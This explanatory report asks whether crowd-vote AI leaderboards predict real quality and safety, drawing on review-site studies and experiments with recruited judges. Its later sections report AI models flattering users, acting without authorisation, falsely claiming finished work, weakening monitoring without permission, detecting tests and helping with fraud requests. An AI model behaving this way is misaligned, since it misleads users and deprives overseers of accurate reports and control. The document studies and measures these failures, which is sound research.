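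Review sites have faced the same suspicion for years. Yelp sells advertising to the restaurants it lists, and some owners have accused it of hiding good reviews of businesses that refuse to advertise. Luca and Zervas studied Boston restaurants and found no sign that Yelp's filter treated reviews of advertisers differently. They could see only which restaurants were advertising at the time, not which had advertised earlier or turned down an offer. The result is reassuring about Yelp's filter in Boston, but it doesn't establish that payment never affects ratings.

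A site that takes a commission on sales, such as a hotel-booking site, may instead be tempted to give everyone high ratings, because it gains when customers trust what they see and buy. Arena has nothing to gain from inflating every score because its scores are relative. Favouring one paying developer would push another down, so paying developers have a reason to watch each other. Developers who pay nothing have less protection, because a rule that helps all the large companies at the expense of university labs would upset none of Arena's paying customers.

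IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena described itself as a neutral third party when it announced the October investment. At the same time, Arena introduced a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Its customers therefore now depend on it to judge their models' conduct as well as their popularity.

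As safeguards, Arena cites published rules that apply to every developer, open code for calculating the ranking, and regular releases of data. Outsiders can use these to check the ranking calculation but not private testing, because Arena removes battles involving privately tested models from its releases.

The audit's data end in April 2025, five months before Arena sold its first evaluation, so this service didn't cause the unequal treatment the audit found, and the audit can't show whether payment has made a difference since. To repeat Luca and Zervas's study on Arena, researchers would have to compare how often models from paying and non-paying developers appear in battles, how soon Arena retires them and how many variants it accepts from each group. They would need a list of Arena's customers and its records of private battles.

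## Studies with recruited judges of AI answers

Arena's data doesn't show how old voters are or how they would have reacted to a different answer. Researchers can learn both by recruiting the judges and controlling what they see. Some have recruited large panels to represent the general public in ranking models. Others have run experiments in which judges receive answers that differ in one respect, such as flattery, the wording of a refusal or the name attached.

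### A panel matched to the census

HUMAINE is a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that Prolific paid 23,404 people in the US and UK £9 an hour to compare 28 models. It recruited them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each judge picked a topic and wrote at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at the same time. The judge then chose a winner or a tie, first on four qualities and then overall.

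The calculation extends the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustment for each group's tastes, then weights the groups by their share of the census population. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

Judges' rankings differed more by age than by any other trait Prolific recorded. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral AI's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Prolific had recruited groups of similar size, so chance alone should have shifted all three sets of rankings by about the same amount.

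Smaller groups soon run short of votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed a later version of the data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models. Even after it narrowed the list to 15 models, the smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models.

### Judges seldom see a difference in safety

HUMAINE's judges declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner. On "trust, ethics and safety", they did so in 65%. The statistical model gives the chance of a tie as

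P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η measures the gap between the two models, and ν measures how readily judges call a tie on that quality. For two equal models, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 3.7 gives 65% ties, and a ν of 0.22 gives 10%. At these rates, a panel needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons on safety as overall to collect the same number of clear choices.

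Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may really be about equally safe, or ordinary conversations may offer few opportunities for unsafe answers. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since 71.5% of the conversations were simple requests for information. Arena's voters make a single overall choice between answers. If they are like HUMAINE's judges, they usually see no difference in safety and pick a winner on other grounds.

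Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, which sells access to its participants. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes these participants as a way to make evaluations fair and reliable, so the company gains if developers lose confidence in volunteer votes. Prolific has released its data, so outsiders can check the ranking, but it is harder to check whether people who take paid surveys resemble others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and her colleagues acknowledge that they didn't balance the panel by gender, education or social class.

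### Scale AI's contributors

Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, launched its own ranking, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company's chat app occasionally invites users to compare two anonymous answers, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival. They can decline only before they see the answers. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), these contributors are unpaid but get free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

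Scale AI advertises the rankings as representative. Its contributors live in more than 100 countries, but 89% have a college degree, more than half have an advanced or professional degree, and only 7% are 55 or older.

A young crowd can matter even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose a model wins 60% of battles among people under 35, 50% among those aged 35 to 54, and 40% among older people. If the three groups are equally large, it wins half of its battles. With Showdown's mix of ages it wins

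0.582 × 60% + 0.344 × 50% + 0.074 × 40% = 55%

which amounts to a lead of about 35 rating points. The win rates are invented, but they show what Arena could be missing by not knowing its voters' ages.

Showdown's ranking also depends heavily on the adjustment for style, which covers length, formatting and loading time.

| Model | Rank without the adjustment | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
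| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |

Length had the largest effect on the two Gemini models. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Slower answers also did better, perhaps because people take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI warns that something it didn't measure could explain this pattern.

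HUMAINE, which doesn't adjust for style, ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Showdown ranked it fourth after adjusting for style, but first without the adjustment. For this model, the choice of statistical method therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of judges did.

It is harder to tell how far either panel departs from Arena. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place in Scale Labs' standings and was second on Arena in September, so the two crowds can agree near the top. The topics they judge also differ. Coding made up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts, at the low end of the estimates for Arena, and technical help was only 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations. A cleaner comparison would show answers from real Arena battles to a panel matched to the census and count how often the panel reversed the crowd's verdict.

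### Mistakes that judges miss

A representative panel can still prefer wrong answers. People often can't check an answer, and they seem to rely on how coherent it is when deciding whether to trust it. Coherence is a sensible clue, but false answers can also be coherent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Their trust depended more on whether the chatbot seemed coherent and consistent than on whether it seemed warm, and the type of topic made no difference.

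Earlier studies found similar weaknesses. As Petrova and colleagues summarise it, Hosking and co-authors (2024) showed that people give too little weight to factual errors when rating answers and are swayed by an assertive tone. Junlong Li and co-authors (2024) found that people favour answers that share their views and are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are. Wen and co-authors (2024) reported that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers more convincing.

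Expert judges don't always produce a clear ranking, even though they should catch more errors in their own field. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from one to five. Claude averaged 4.02, Gemini 3.81, GPT-4o 3.75 and Llama 3.38. Llama was clearly behind, but the differences among the other three could have been due to chance. The ratings for each chatbot also varied by about a point either way, so a chatbot with a good average could still have given some poor answers.

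Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations, and Prolific didn't select judges for medical knowledge. Researchers would have to have doctors and patients judge the same answers to find out which errors only the doctors catch.

### People prefer advice that takes their side

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong. Arena's vote records suggest that compliments help an answer win, but they can't show how compliments affect the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US.

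In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants read a single reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with that judgement. In the third experiment, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unacceptable.

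| Effect of the flattering reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, source also varied | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality, on a seven-point scale | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering replies more. When Cheng and colleagues asked them to write to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like made no clear difference to how strongly participants believed they were right.

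These results don't show how much people like flattery in itself, because the experiments included no neutral reply for comparison. Some of the gap in quality ratings may come from dislike of being scolded, especially in the live chats, where the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove. Each person also saw only one reply, whereas an Arena voter sees two and may find flattery easier to spot next to a frank answer.

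Real models do flatter people, however. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the forum had judged a writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The experiments used a version of GPT-4o that predated the update that drew public complaints about flattery.

Warnings did little to protect people from a flattering chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with such a chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their interest in using it again by 0.15. A longer version, which added that such behaviour can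 harm relationships, also lowered the rated quality of the answers by 0.14.

Neither warning clearly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results are still consistent with a modest benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. But a reader who knows that a model flatters may rate it lower and still be swayed by it, so a model's crowd score can fall without its influence on users falling too.

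### How to refuse

A refusal also tells users something they don't want to hear, and its wording affects how much they mind. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge eight exchanges each, or 3,840 in total. Each request sounded harmless but came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a light-hearted book or to offend people.

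The researchers used GPT-4o to write five kinds of answer. One helped fully, one refused flatly, one refused and explained why, and one refused but suggested a related topic. The fifth, partial compliance, offered general information without usable details or an explicit refusal.

People liked full help best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance was by far the best of the other answers, lowering ratings such as satisfaction and helpfulness less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explaining the refusal was rated slightly better than changing the subject, particularly on how transparent the model's decision seemed.

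This fits the real votes on Arena, where ethical refusals won only 8% of their battles. The experiment is stronger evidence that wording matters because it varied the wording randomly, while refusals on Arena may come from models that are weaker in other ways. It is much weaker evidence that people want dangerous help, because Zheng and colleagues screened every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful and couldn't verify that participants stayed in the role of someone with bad intentions.

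Partial compliance has a drawback that satisfaction ratings won't capture. The answer is deliberately vague and creates what Zheng and colleagues describe as an illusion of compliance, so a user with a good reason for asking may not realise that the model has withheld information. After a plain refusal, that user would at least know to look elsewhere.

The nine language models in the study seldom used this approach on their own. The researchers also tested six programs of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last. Zheng and colleagues think this conflicts with what users want. If developers trained on crowd votes instead, models would probably learn to refuse more vaguely.

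### Does a model's name change the verdict?

Herding on Arena would require voters to recognise a model and favour it because of its reputation. The most direct test would be to show people two answers under the names of well-known models, swap the names for a random half of the people, and count how many votes changed. No published experiment seems to have done this with human voters. Pulse Labs' *When branding removed, GPT fans often prefer Bard responses* makes a similar claim, but it gives no details of a study and is an advertisement for the company's research service.

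The closest experiment with human participants varied a chatbot's stated nationality. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced GPT-4o to 403 US adults as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The chatbot then argued against each person's view on government surveillance or social media. Before the debate, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's integrity and good intentions less, by 0.26 standard deviations, but considered it just as capable. Afterwards, participants had moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and its stated nationality made no clear difference.

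Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.28 standard deviations. The two names were also invented, so they had a nationality but no track record. Someone who has used Claude or ChatGPT every day for a year may react quite differently to a familiar name.

Telling people that a human wrote a text has a larger effect. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the stated source, participants all read the same AI-written replies. Those who believed a person wrote them rated the quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the stated source didn't change how right participants felt. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found a similar preference when people rated their trust in online commenters. Trust averaged 3.69 with a human label, 2.93 with an AI label and 2.83 with no label. The human label seems to have raised trust, while the AI label made little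 difference. Both answers in an Arena battle come from AI, so this bias shouldn't favor either one.

Researchers have swapped the names of real models in studies where the judges were AI models, not people. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini chose its own text 45% of the time when there were no names, 11% when the text was labeled as Gemini's and 51% when it was labeled as Claude's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI judges on 200 medical questions and found a much smaller effect, with the correct names reducing the judges' preference for their own answers by about 8%. We can't infer much about people from either result, but both are reasons to hide names when a language model does the voting.

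### What paid judges and set tasks leave out

Arena's voters are unrepresentative, but their votes may be more useful than HUMAINE's ratings to someone choosing a model to write code. People who come to Arena with a broken program or a difficult letter have a reason to care which answer works. HUMAINE's judges had to think of a topic, and few brought technical problems.

Supervision may also change how people judge. Prolific used an AI model to watch for careless messages and removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants. Its judges should therefore vote more carefully than volunteers who click and leave, but they may also be more patient with long answers than they would be unsupervised.

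Even large panels are too small to catch rare failures. HUMAINE's 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, come to about 24,000 comparisons, or about 1,700 for each model. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 500 conversations would do so three or four times, probably to someone who couldn't recognise the danger. An AI model that reviewed the transcripts rated 93% of the conversations as achieving what the user wanted, so judges rarely saw a model fail.

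Experiments can create situations that ordinary conversations lack, but researchers have to keep them mild. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they chose relatively low-stakes disputes for their study of people's own conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone. They also screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mostly or entirely because they couldn't recall a similar conflict. The remaining participants reported straight after the chat whether they meant to apologise, but the researchers didn't follow up to find out whether they did.

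## Do crowd scores predict independently measured quality or safety?

People who compare answers in ordinary conversations rarely see a model fail, so their votes are weak evidence of which models fail least. To find out whether popular products, services or models are also good or safe, researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. They have used laboratory tests, hygiene inspections and death rates to assess products and services. They can assess AI models by putting them all through the same difficult situations or by examining what they did during real work.

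### Star ratings and laboratory tests

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit, buys products and tests them in its own laboratories. The best-known comparison of its scores with star ratings is *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016), which used Amazon ratings for 1,272 products. The products came from 120 categories in which people largely agree on what makes one product better than another, including safety equipment such as car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms.

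If one product has a higher user rating than another, there is a 57% chance that it also did better in the tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is the main result, reported in the University of Colorado Boulder press release *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*.

If ratings and test scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of r between them puts a random pair of products in the right order with probability

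½ + arcsin(r) / π

Getting 57% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, while getting 75% right would require a correlation of 0.71.

Part of the problem is that many products have too few ratings. Suppose buyers like one kettle 0.2 stars more than another on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. With 20 ratings each, the preferred kettle has the higher average about 70% of the time. With 200 ratings each, it does so 95% of the time.

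More ratings would not remove the influence of price and brand, however. De Langhe and colleagues found that, among products with the same Consumer Reports score, users rated expensive products and premium brands higher. Arena hides the developer's name, the equivalent of a brand, until after the vote.

The ratings also failed to predict resale prices. De Langhe argues that reliable products should keep more of their value, so resale prices offer a check that doesn't depend on Consumer Reports' judgement. The check is imperfect because these prices also reflect fashion and how many people are selling the product.

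### What a star rating is for

Some marketing researchers think ratings shouldn't be judged by how well they match laboratory scores. Meister and Reinholtz (2022) explain in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable* that Simonson considers it a strength that customers judge a product on its own. Shoppers can then learn from the rating what the product is like to own. A kettle that pours well and looks nice may deserve five stars even if a rival boils water faster. Few shoppers consult Consumer Reports, and many read the written reviews as well as the average rating, so a poor match with laboratory scores doesn't make reviews useless.

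This argument is a good defence of kettle ratings but a weaker defence of smoke alarm ratings. An owner who has never had a fire knows whether the alarm was easy to install and how often cooking set it off, but not whether it would wake them in time.

The defence also depends on shoppers understanding what an average means. De Langhe and colleagues found that shoppers rely heavily on the average rating to judge quality, more than on price or the number of ratings. They trust an average from a handful of buyers about as much as one from many. So a rating can truthfully record how satisfied buyers were and still mislead people who read it as a test result.

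Meister and Reinholtz tested what happens when people rate items separately and others then use those ratings to compare the items. They paid online workers to count zeros in grids of digits and varied only the bonus for each correct answer.

| | Bonus 90% of the time | Bonus 10% of the time | Average bonus | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid task | 5 cents | 25 cents | 7 cents | 3.73 stars |
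| Worse-paid task | 5 cents | 4 cents | 4.9 cents | 4.44 stars |

Each of the 201 raters did one randomly assigned task. Most people in both groups received 5 cents, which disappointed those who had hoped for 25 and was a small win for those who could have received 4.

The researchers then let 497 new workers choose a task. Of those who saw only the pay, 4% chose the worse task, compared with 92% of those who saw only the star ratings. Of those who saw both, 15% still chose the worse task.

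The researchers designed the tasks to produce this reversal, so the experiment can't show how often it happens with real products. It does show that ratings can favor the worse option even when every rater is honest and there is no self-selection. Workers who had seen both pay schemes before choosing gave a similar pattern of ratings, so knowing about the alternative didn't solve the problem.

Arena avoids this problem because its voters see both answers before they judge. Someone shown the two bonus schemes side by side would nearly always prefer the one that pays more. But the comparison helps only with differences that voters can see, and they often can't tell whether a medical answer is correct.

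### Hygiene inspections and hospital records

Restaurant customers can't see most of the kitchen. In *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), Kang and co-authors trained a program to predict the results of Seattle hygiene inspections from Yelp reviews. The program correctly distinguished restaurants with severe violations from those with none more than 82% of the time, so reviews seemed to be a useful guide for inspectors.

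*Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) reanalysed the data behind the earlier result, which came from 612 inspections with very good or very bad scores, out of about 13,000. Across all the inspections, a restaurant's own inspection history predicted its next score better than its reviews did, and adding the reviews to that history did not significantly improve the predictions.

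Comparing only extreme cases makes a weak signal look strong. The correlation of 0.22 from the product study is enough to put 57% of random pairs in the right order, but that rises to about 77% when each pair has one item from the top 2.5% and one from the bottom 2.5%. A study of AI models can overstate a measure's accuracy in the same way if it compares the newest large models with small, old ones, because almost any measure will separate those two groups. A reader choosing between the top five models needs to know how well the measure works among those five.

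Hospital ratings agree somewhat better with outside measures. Bardach and co-authors (2013) compared Yelp ratings of 962 US hospitals with official statistics. Hospitals with more high ratings also tended to score better in a national patient survey, with a correlation of 0.49. They tended to have lower death rates too, but those correlations were weaker, at 0.19 for heart attacks and 0.14 for pneumonia.

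The national survey covers things patients can judge, such as whether nurses listened to them and whether the ward was quiet. Patients have little way of knowing whether their hospital saves more heart attack patients than others nearby. Better-run hospitals may give patients a better experience and also save more of them, which would explain why the ratings contain some information about survival.

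Daskivich and co-authors (2018) found no significant link between individual doctors' online ratings and measures of their clinical performance. They studied 78 specialists, too few to rule out a weak relationship. With a sample of that size, they had less than an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2.

### A popular model in a safety test

Prolific, which runs the HUMAINE leaderboard, has also tested models for safety. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests 24 models in 904 situations where behaving well has a downside. In one, a user presents a business plan with bad finances and claims experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it stands by its criticism and fails if it backs down because of the user's credentials. Other situations involve simulated tools, conflicting instructions, or users who become more insistent with each message.

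Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

| Model | Place among 24 | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 87.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4 | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 | 57.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24 | 42.8% |

HUMAINE's judges had ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but it failed more than a third of the situations in the safety test. Some of the models that scored above it in that test are newer, but Claude 4 Sonnet came out within months of it and passed far more often. Gemini's two results are compatible because HUMAINE's judges mostly asked for information, while Petrova and Burden looked for situations likely to make a model misbehave.

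A Claude model did the scoring, and Claude models came first and second. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism and found a negligible amount. They also had people score 50 of the conversations, and these scores correlated at 0.84 with Claude's. However, the people and Claude often gave different reasons for a low score and seldom identified the same faults. The overall order is therefore more trustworthy than any explanation of why a particular model failed. Scores in the middle of the table are also close, with 6th and 18th place only 0.55 points apart on the five-point scale.

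Giskard, a French company that sells AI testing, reported a similar mismatch in 2025. In its Phare tests, the models that ranked high on Arena were not necessarily the ones that invented the fewest facts. Like Prolific, Giskard has a commercial reason to show that crowd votes aren't enough. Arena has the opposite interest, and Constantin reports that every major AI lab uses its leaderboard.

### Why popularity and safety can rise together

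Popular models could do better in safety tests even if voters never noticed safety, because a more capable model usually gives answers that people like and may also be better at spotting a trick or following a complicated rule. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between models' general alignment scores and an index of capability from the research group Epoch AI. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the variation in alignment scores (0.72² is 0.52). The correlation comes from only 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.88.

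Suppose that Arena scores have a correlation of 0.8 with capability. If capability were the only link between votes and alignment, the correlation between them would be

0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58

A company could publish that figure and claim that popular models are safer. The claim would be true of the models in the sample, but it wouldn't mean that voters had rewarded safe behaviour. Once a reader knew how capable a model was, its Arena score would add no information about its safety.

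To measure what votes add, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part that capability explains:

(r_vs − r_vc × r_sc) / √[(1 − r_vc²)(1 − r_sc²)]

Here, v, s and c stand for votes, safety and capability. If the correlation between votes and safety were 0.7 in this example, the partial correlation would be about 0.30. Votes would then provide some information about safety beyond what capability provides, but much less than a correlation of 0.7 suggests.

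Safety tests differ in how much they measure capability. Petrova and Burden cite work by Ren and co-authors (2024), who found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents such a rise as progress on safety. On MACHIAVELLI, a test of unethical conduct in text-based games, the correlation with capability was negative. A crowd score could therefore seem to predict better or worse safety, depending on the test.

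The comparison also depends on whether the safety test includes harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would lose most of its battles on Arena. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether models keep refusing when users try common tricks. Such an index should agree with voters more often than a test of refusals alone, because many of the refusals that voters dislike on Arena are responses to harmless requests.

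### Approval and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had evidence that users liked the new version. But the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

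OpenAI trains models with reward signals, scores that push a model towards some kinds of answer and away from others. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the buttons.

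Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

This is one company's account of its own mistake, and the approval came from ChatGPT users, not Arena voters. But as in a crowd vote, people judged answers by whether they liked them. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arena users vote after one answer or a few, when a compliment may still be pleasant and they haven't yet acted on bad advice.

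The case also supports a modest role for expert judgement. A few testers noticed a problem that the user data hadn't shown, although they couldn't say how common it would be. OpenAI could have measured that with a test for sycophancy, but it first had to know to look for sycophancy.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's October 2026 Alignment Index ranks the behaviour of 27 models by counting unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task (which Arena calls "deceptive completion"). The ranking is based on more than 90,000 sessions of agents at work, not on which answers users prefer.

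IT之家 quotes Arena's argument that a fixed test stops working once models can detect that they are being tested. Records of real work are less prone to this problem because ordinary requests are unlikely to look like tests. They also include failures that the user never noticed. If a model falsely says it has created a file, a user who believes it may give it a good rating, but someone checking the record can see that the file is missing.

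Such failures are uncommon but frequent enough to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined 8,600 records of coding agents at work. In the public part of the data, agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of sessions, for example by hiding an error or declaring an incomplete task done. In 1.9%, they seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission.

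Counting failures is a much more sensitive way to compare models than counting votes. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly over the 27 models, each would have about 3,300. If a model oversold in 1.8% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.45 percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish it from a model that oversells in 3% of sessions, but not from one at 2.2%.

### Which selection problems remain

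The coding study warns that each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so its rates for different models aren't reliably comparable. A model that people use for difficult repairs has more chances to fail than one they use for small edits. Arena can avoid this by choosing the model for each session at random. In its account of the first version of its agent ranking, Arena describes doing so and then calculating

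effect of a model = its average outcome − the average for all models

The outcome might be whether the user approved the finished task. Because models are assigned at random, one model's sessions should be no harder on average than another's. If the Alignment Index uses sessions assigned this way, its rates have the same advantage.

Random assignment doesn't make Arena's users representative. In one week, they gave its agents 160,480 tasks. More than a quarter involved writing or debugging code, 10.8% were research and 9.1% were creating documents. A model's rate of unauthorised actions in coding may be a poor guide to what it would do with someone's email or bank account.

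Problems also arise when a measure uses only some of a model's sessions. For example, one of the first signals in the agent ranking was how well a model responds to a user's correction, which Arena can measure only in sessions that include one.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks with a correction | 0 | 40, of which it fixes 36 |
| Hard tasks with a correction | 20, of which it fixes 12 | 40, of which it fixes 20 |
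| Share of corrections that lead to a fix | 60% | 70% |

The weak model seems better at accepting corrections because its mistakes on easy tasks raise the overall share it fixes. The strong model makes fewer mistakes and fixes a larger share of those on hard tasks. Random assignment made the two sets of tasks comparable, but looking only at corrected tasks made them unequal again.

Deceptive completion has a related problem, because a model can falsely claim to have finished only when it hasn't finished. Its rate is

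share of tasks it fails × share of failures it hides

A model that fails 10% of its tasks and hides 30% of those failures hides a failure on 3% of all tasks. A model that fails 40% and hides 10% of those failures does so on 4%, so it ranks lower. The first is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid being misled on similar tasks, but the second is better for someone who wants a model that admits its failures. Publishing both the failure rate and the share of failures hidden would let readers decide, and would also show whether a model improved by failing less often or by hiding a smaller share of its failures.

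Arena's agent ranking could even reward some of what the index penalizes. Its signals included messages of praise and a button users press to approve a finished task. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who doesn't check the work may approve it. Arena updated the signals in November 2026, but any signal that relies on the user's satisfaction will have this weakness.

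The published order gives little basis for judging whether popularity predicts good conduct, because the comparison with the votes rests on two models ranked at different dates. In the preliminary index results that IT之家 reported, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth out of 27 and a Claude Fable model was ninth. Opus 5.5 was fifth out of 427 in the text ranking in late November, so the two positions aren't equivalent. Claude Fable 5 had led the text ranking in early September, but IT之家 doesn't say which version of Fable was ninth on the index.

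### The same dangerous request five times

The Alignment Index covers models that misbehave during ordinary work. In December 2026, Arena published a separate ranking of how often agents carry out dangerous requests. It chose 735 such requests, including ones about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave 15 open-weight models each request five times in an environment without internet access. Another AI model judged whether the agent had actually helped.

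| Model | Helped, share of all runs | Helped at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 8.4% | |
| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | 15% | 28.8% |

*Arena首份智能体安全榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, gives the five-run figure only for MiniMax's model and the average. The five-run figure is closer to the risk than the single-attempt average, because someone who wants help with a fraud can ask again.

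The two columns also show that the models weren't choosing at random. If MiniMax's model had been equally likely to help with every request, it would have helped at least once with

1 − (1 − 0.442)^5 = 95%

of them. It never helped with almost a third, and it helped with the others in about 3.2 of five runs on average. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by looking at which requests succeed. Across all the models, agents helped with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of requests for cyberattacks.

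Agents that started by using a tool helped in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for agents that started by writing a reply. This doesn't prove that making agents write first would make them safer, because models may start with a tool when they don't identify a request as dangerous. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before refusing. A test based only on the final message would have counted those cases as refusals.

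These differences would barely affect ratings based on votes. Arena's 735 requests were about one in every 245 of the conversations it searched. If dangerous requests were that common in battles, and voters always voted against models that helped, the gap between the MiniMax model and Inkling 2 Small would be about 0.6 rating points, using the same calculation as for other rare failures. The real effect might favour the MiniMax model, since the people who made these requests presumably wanted help.

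Arena has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way, though it plans to. The results therefore leave out at least four of the top five models in November's text ranking. Once Arena has tested them, researchers could compare test results with vote scores across enough top models to avoid the Seattle study's mistake.
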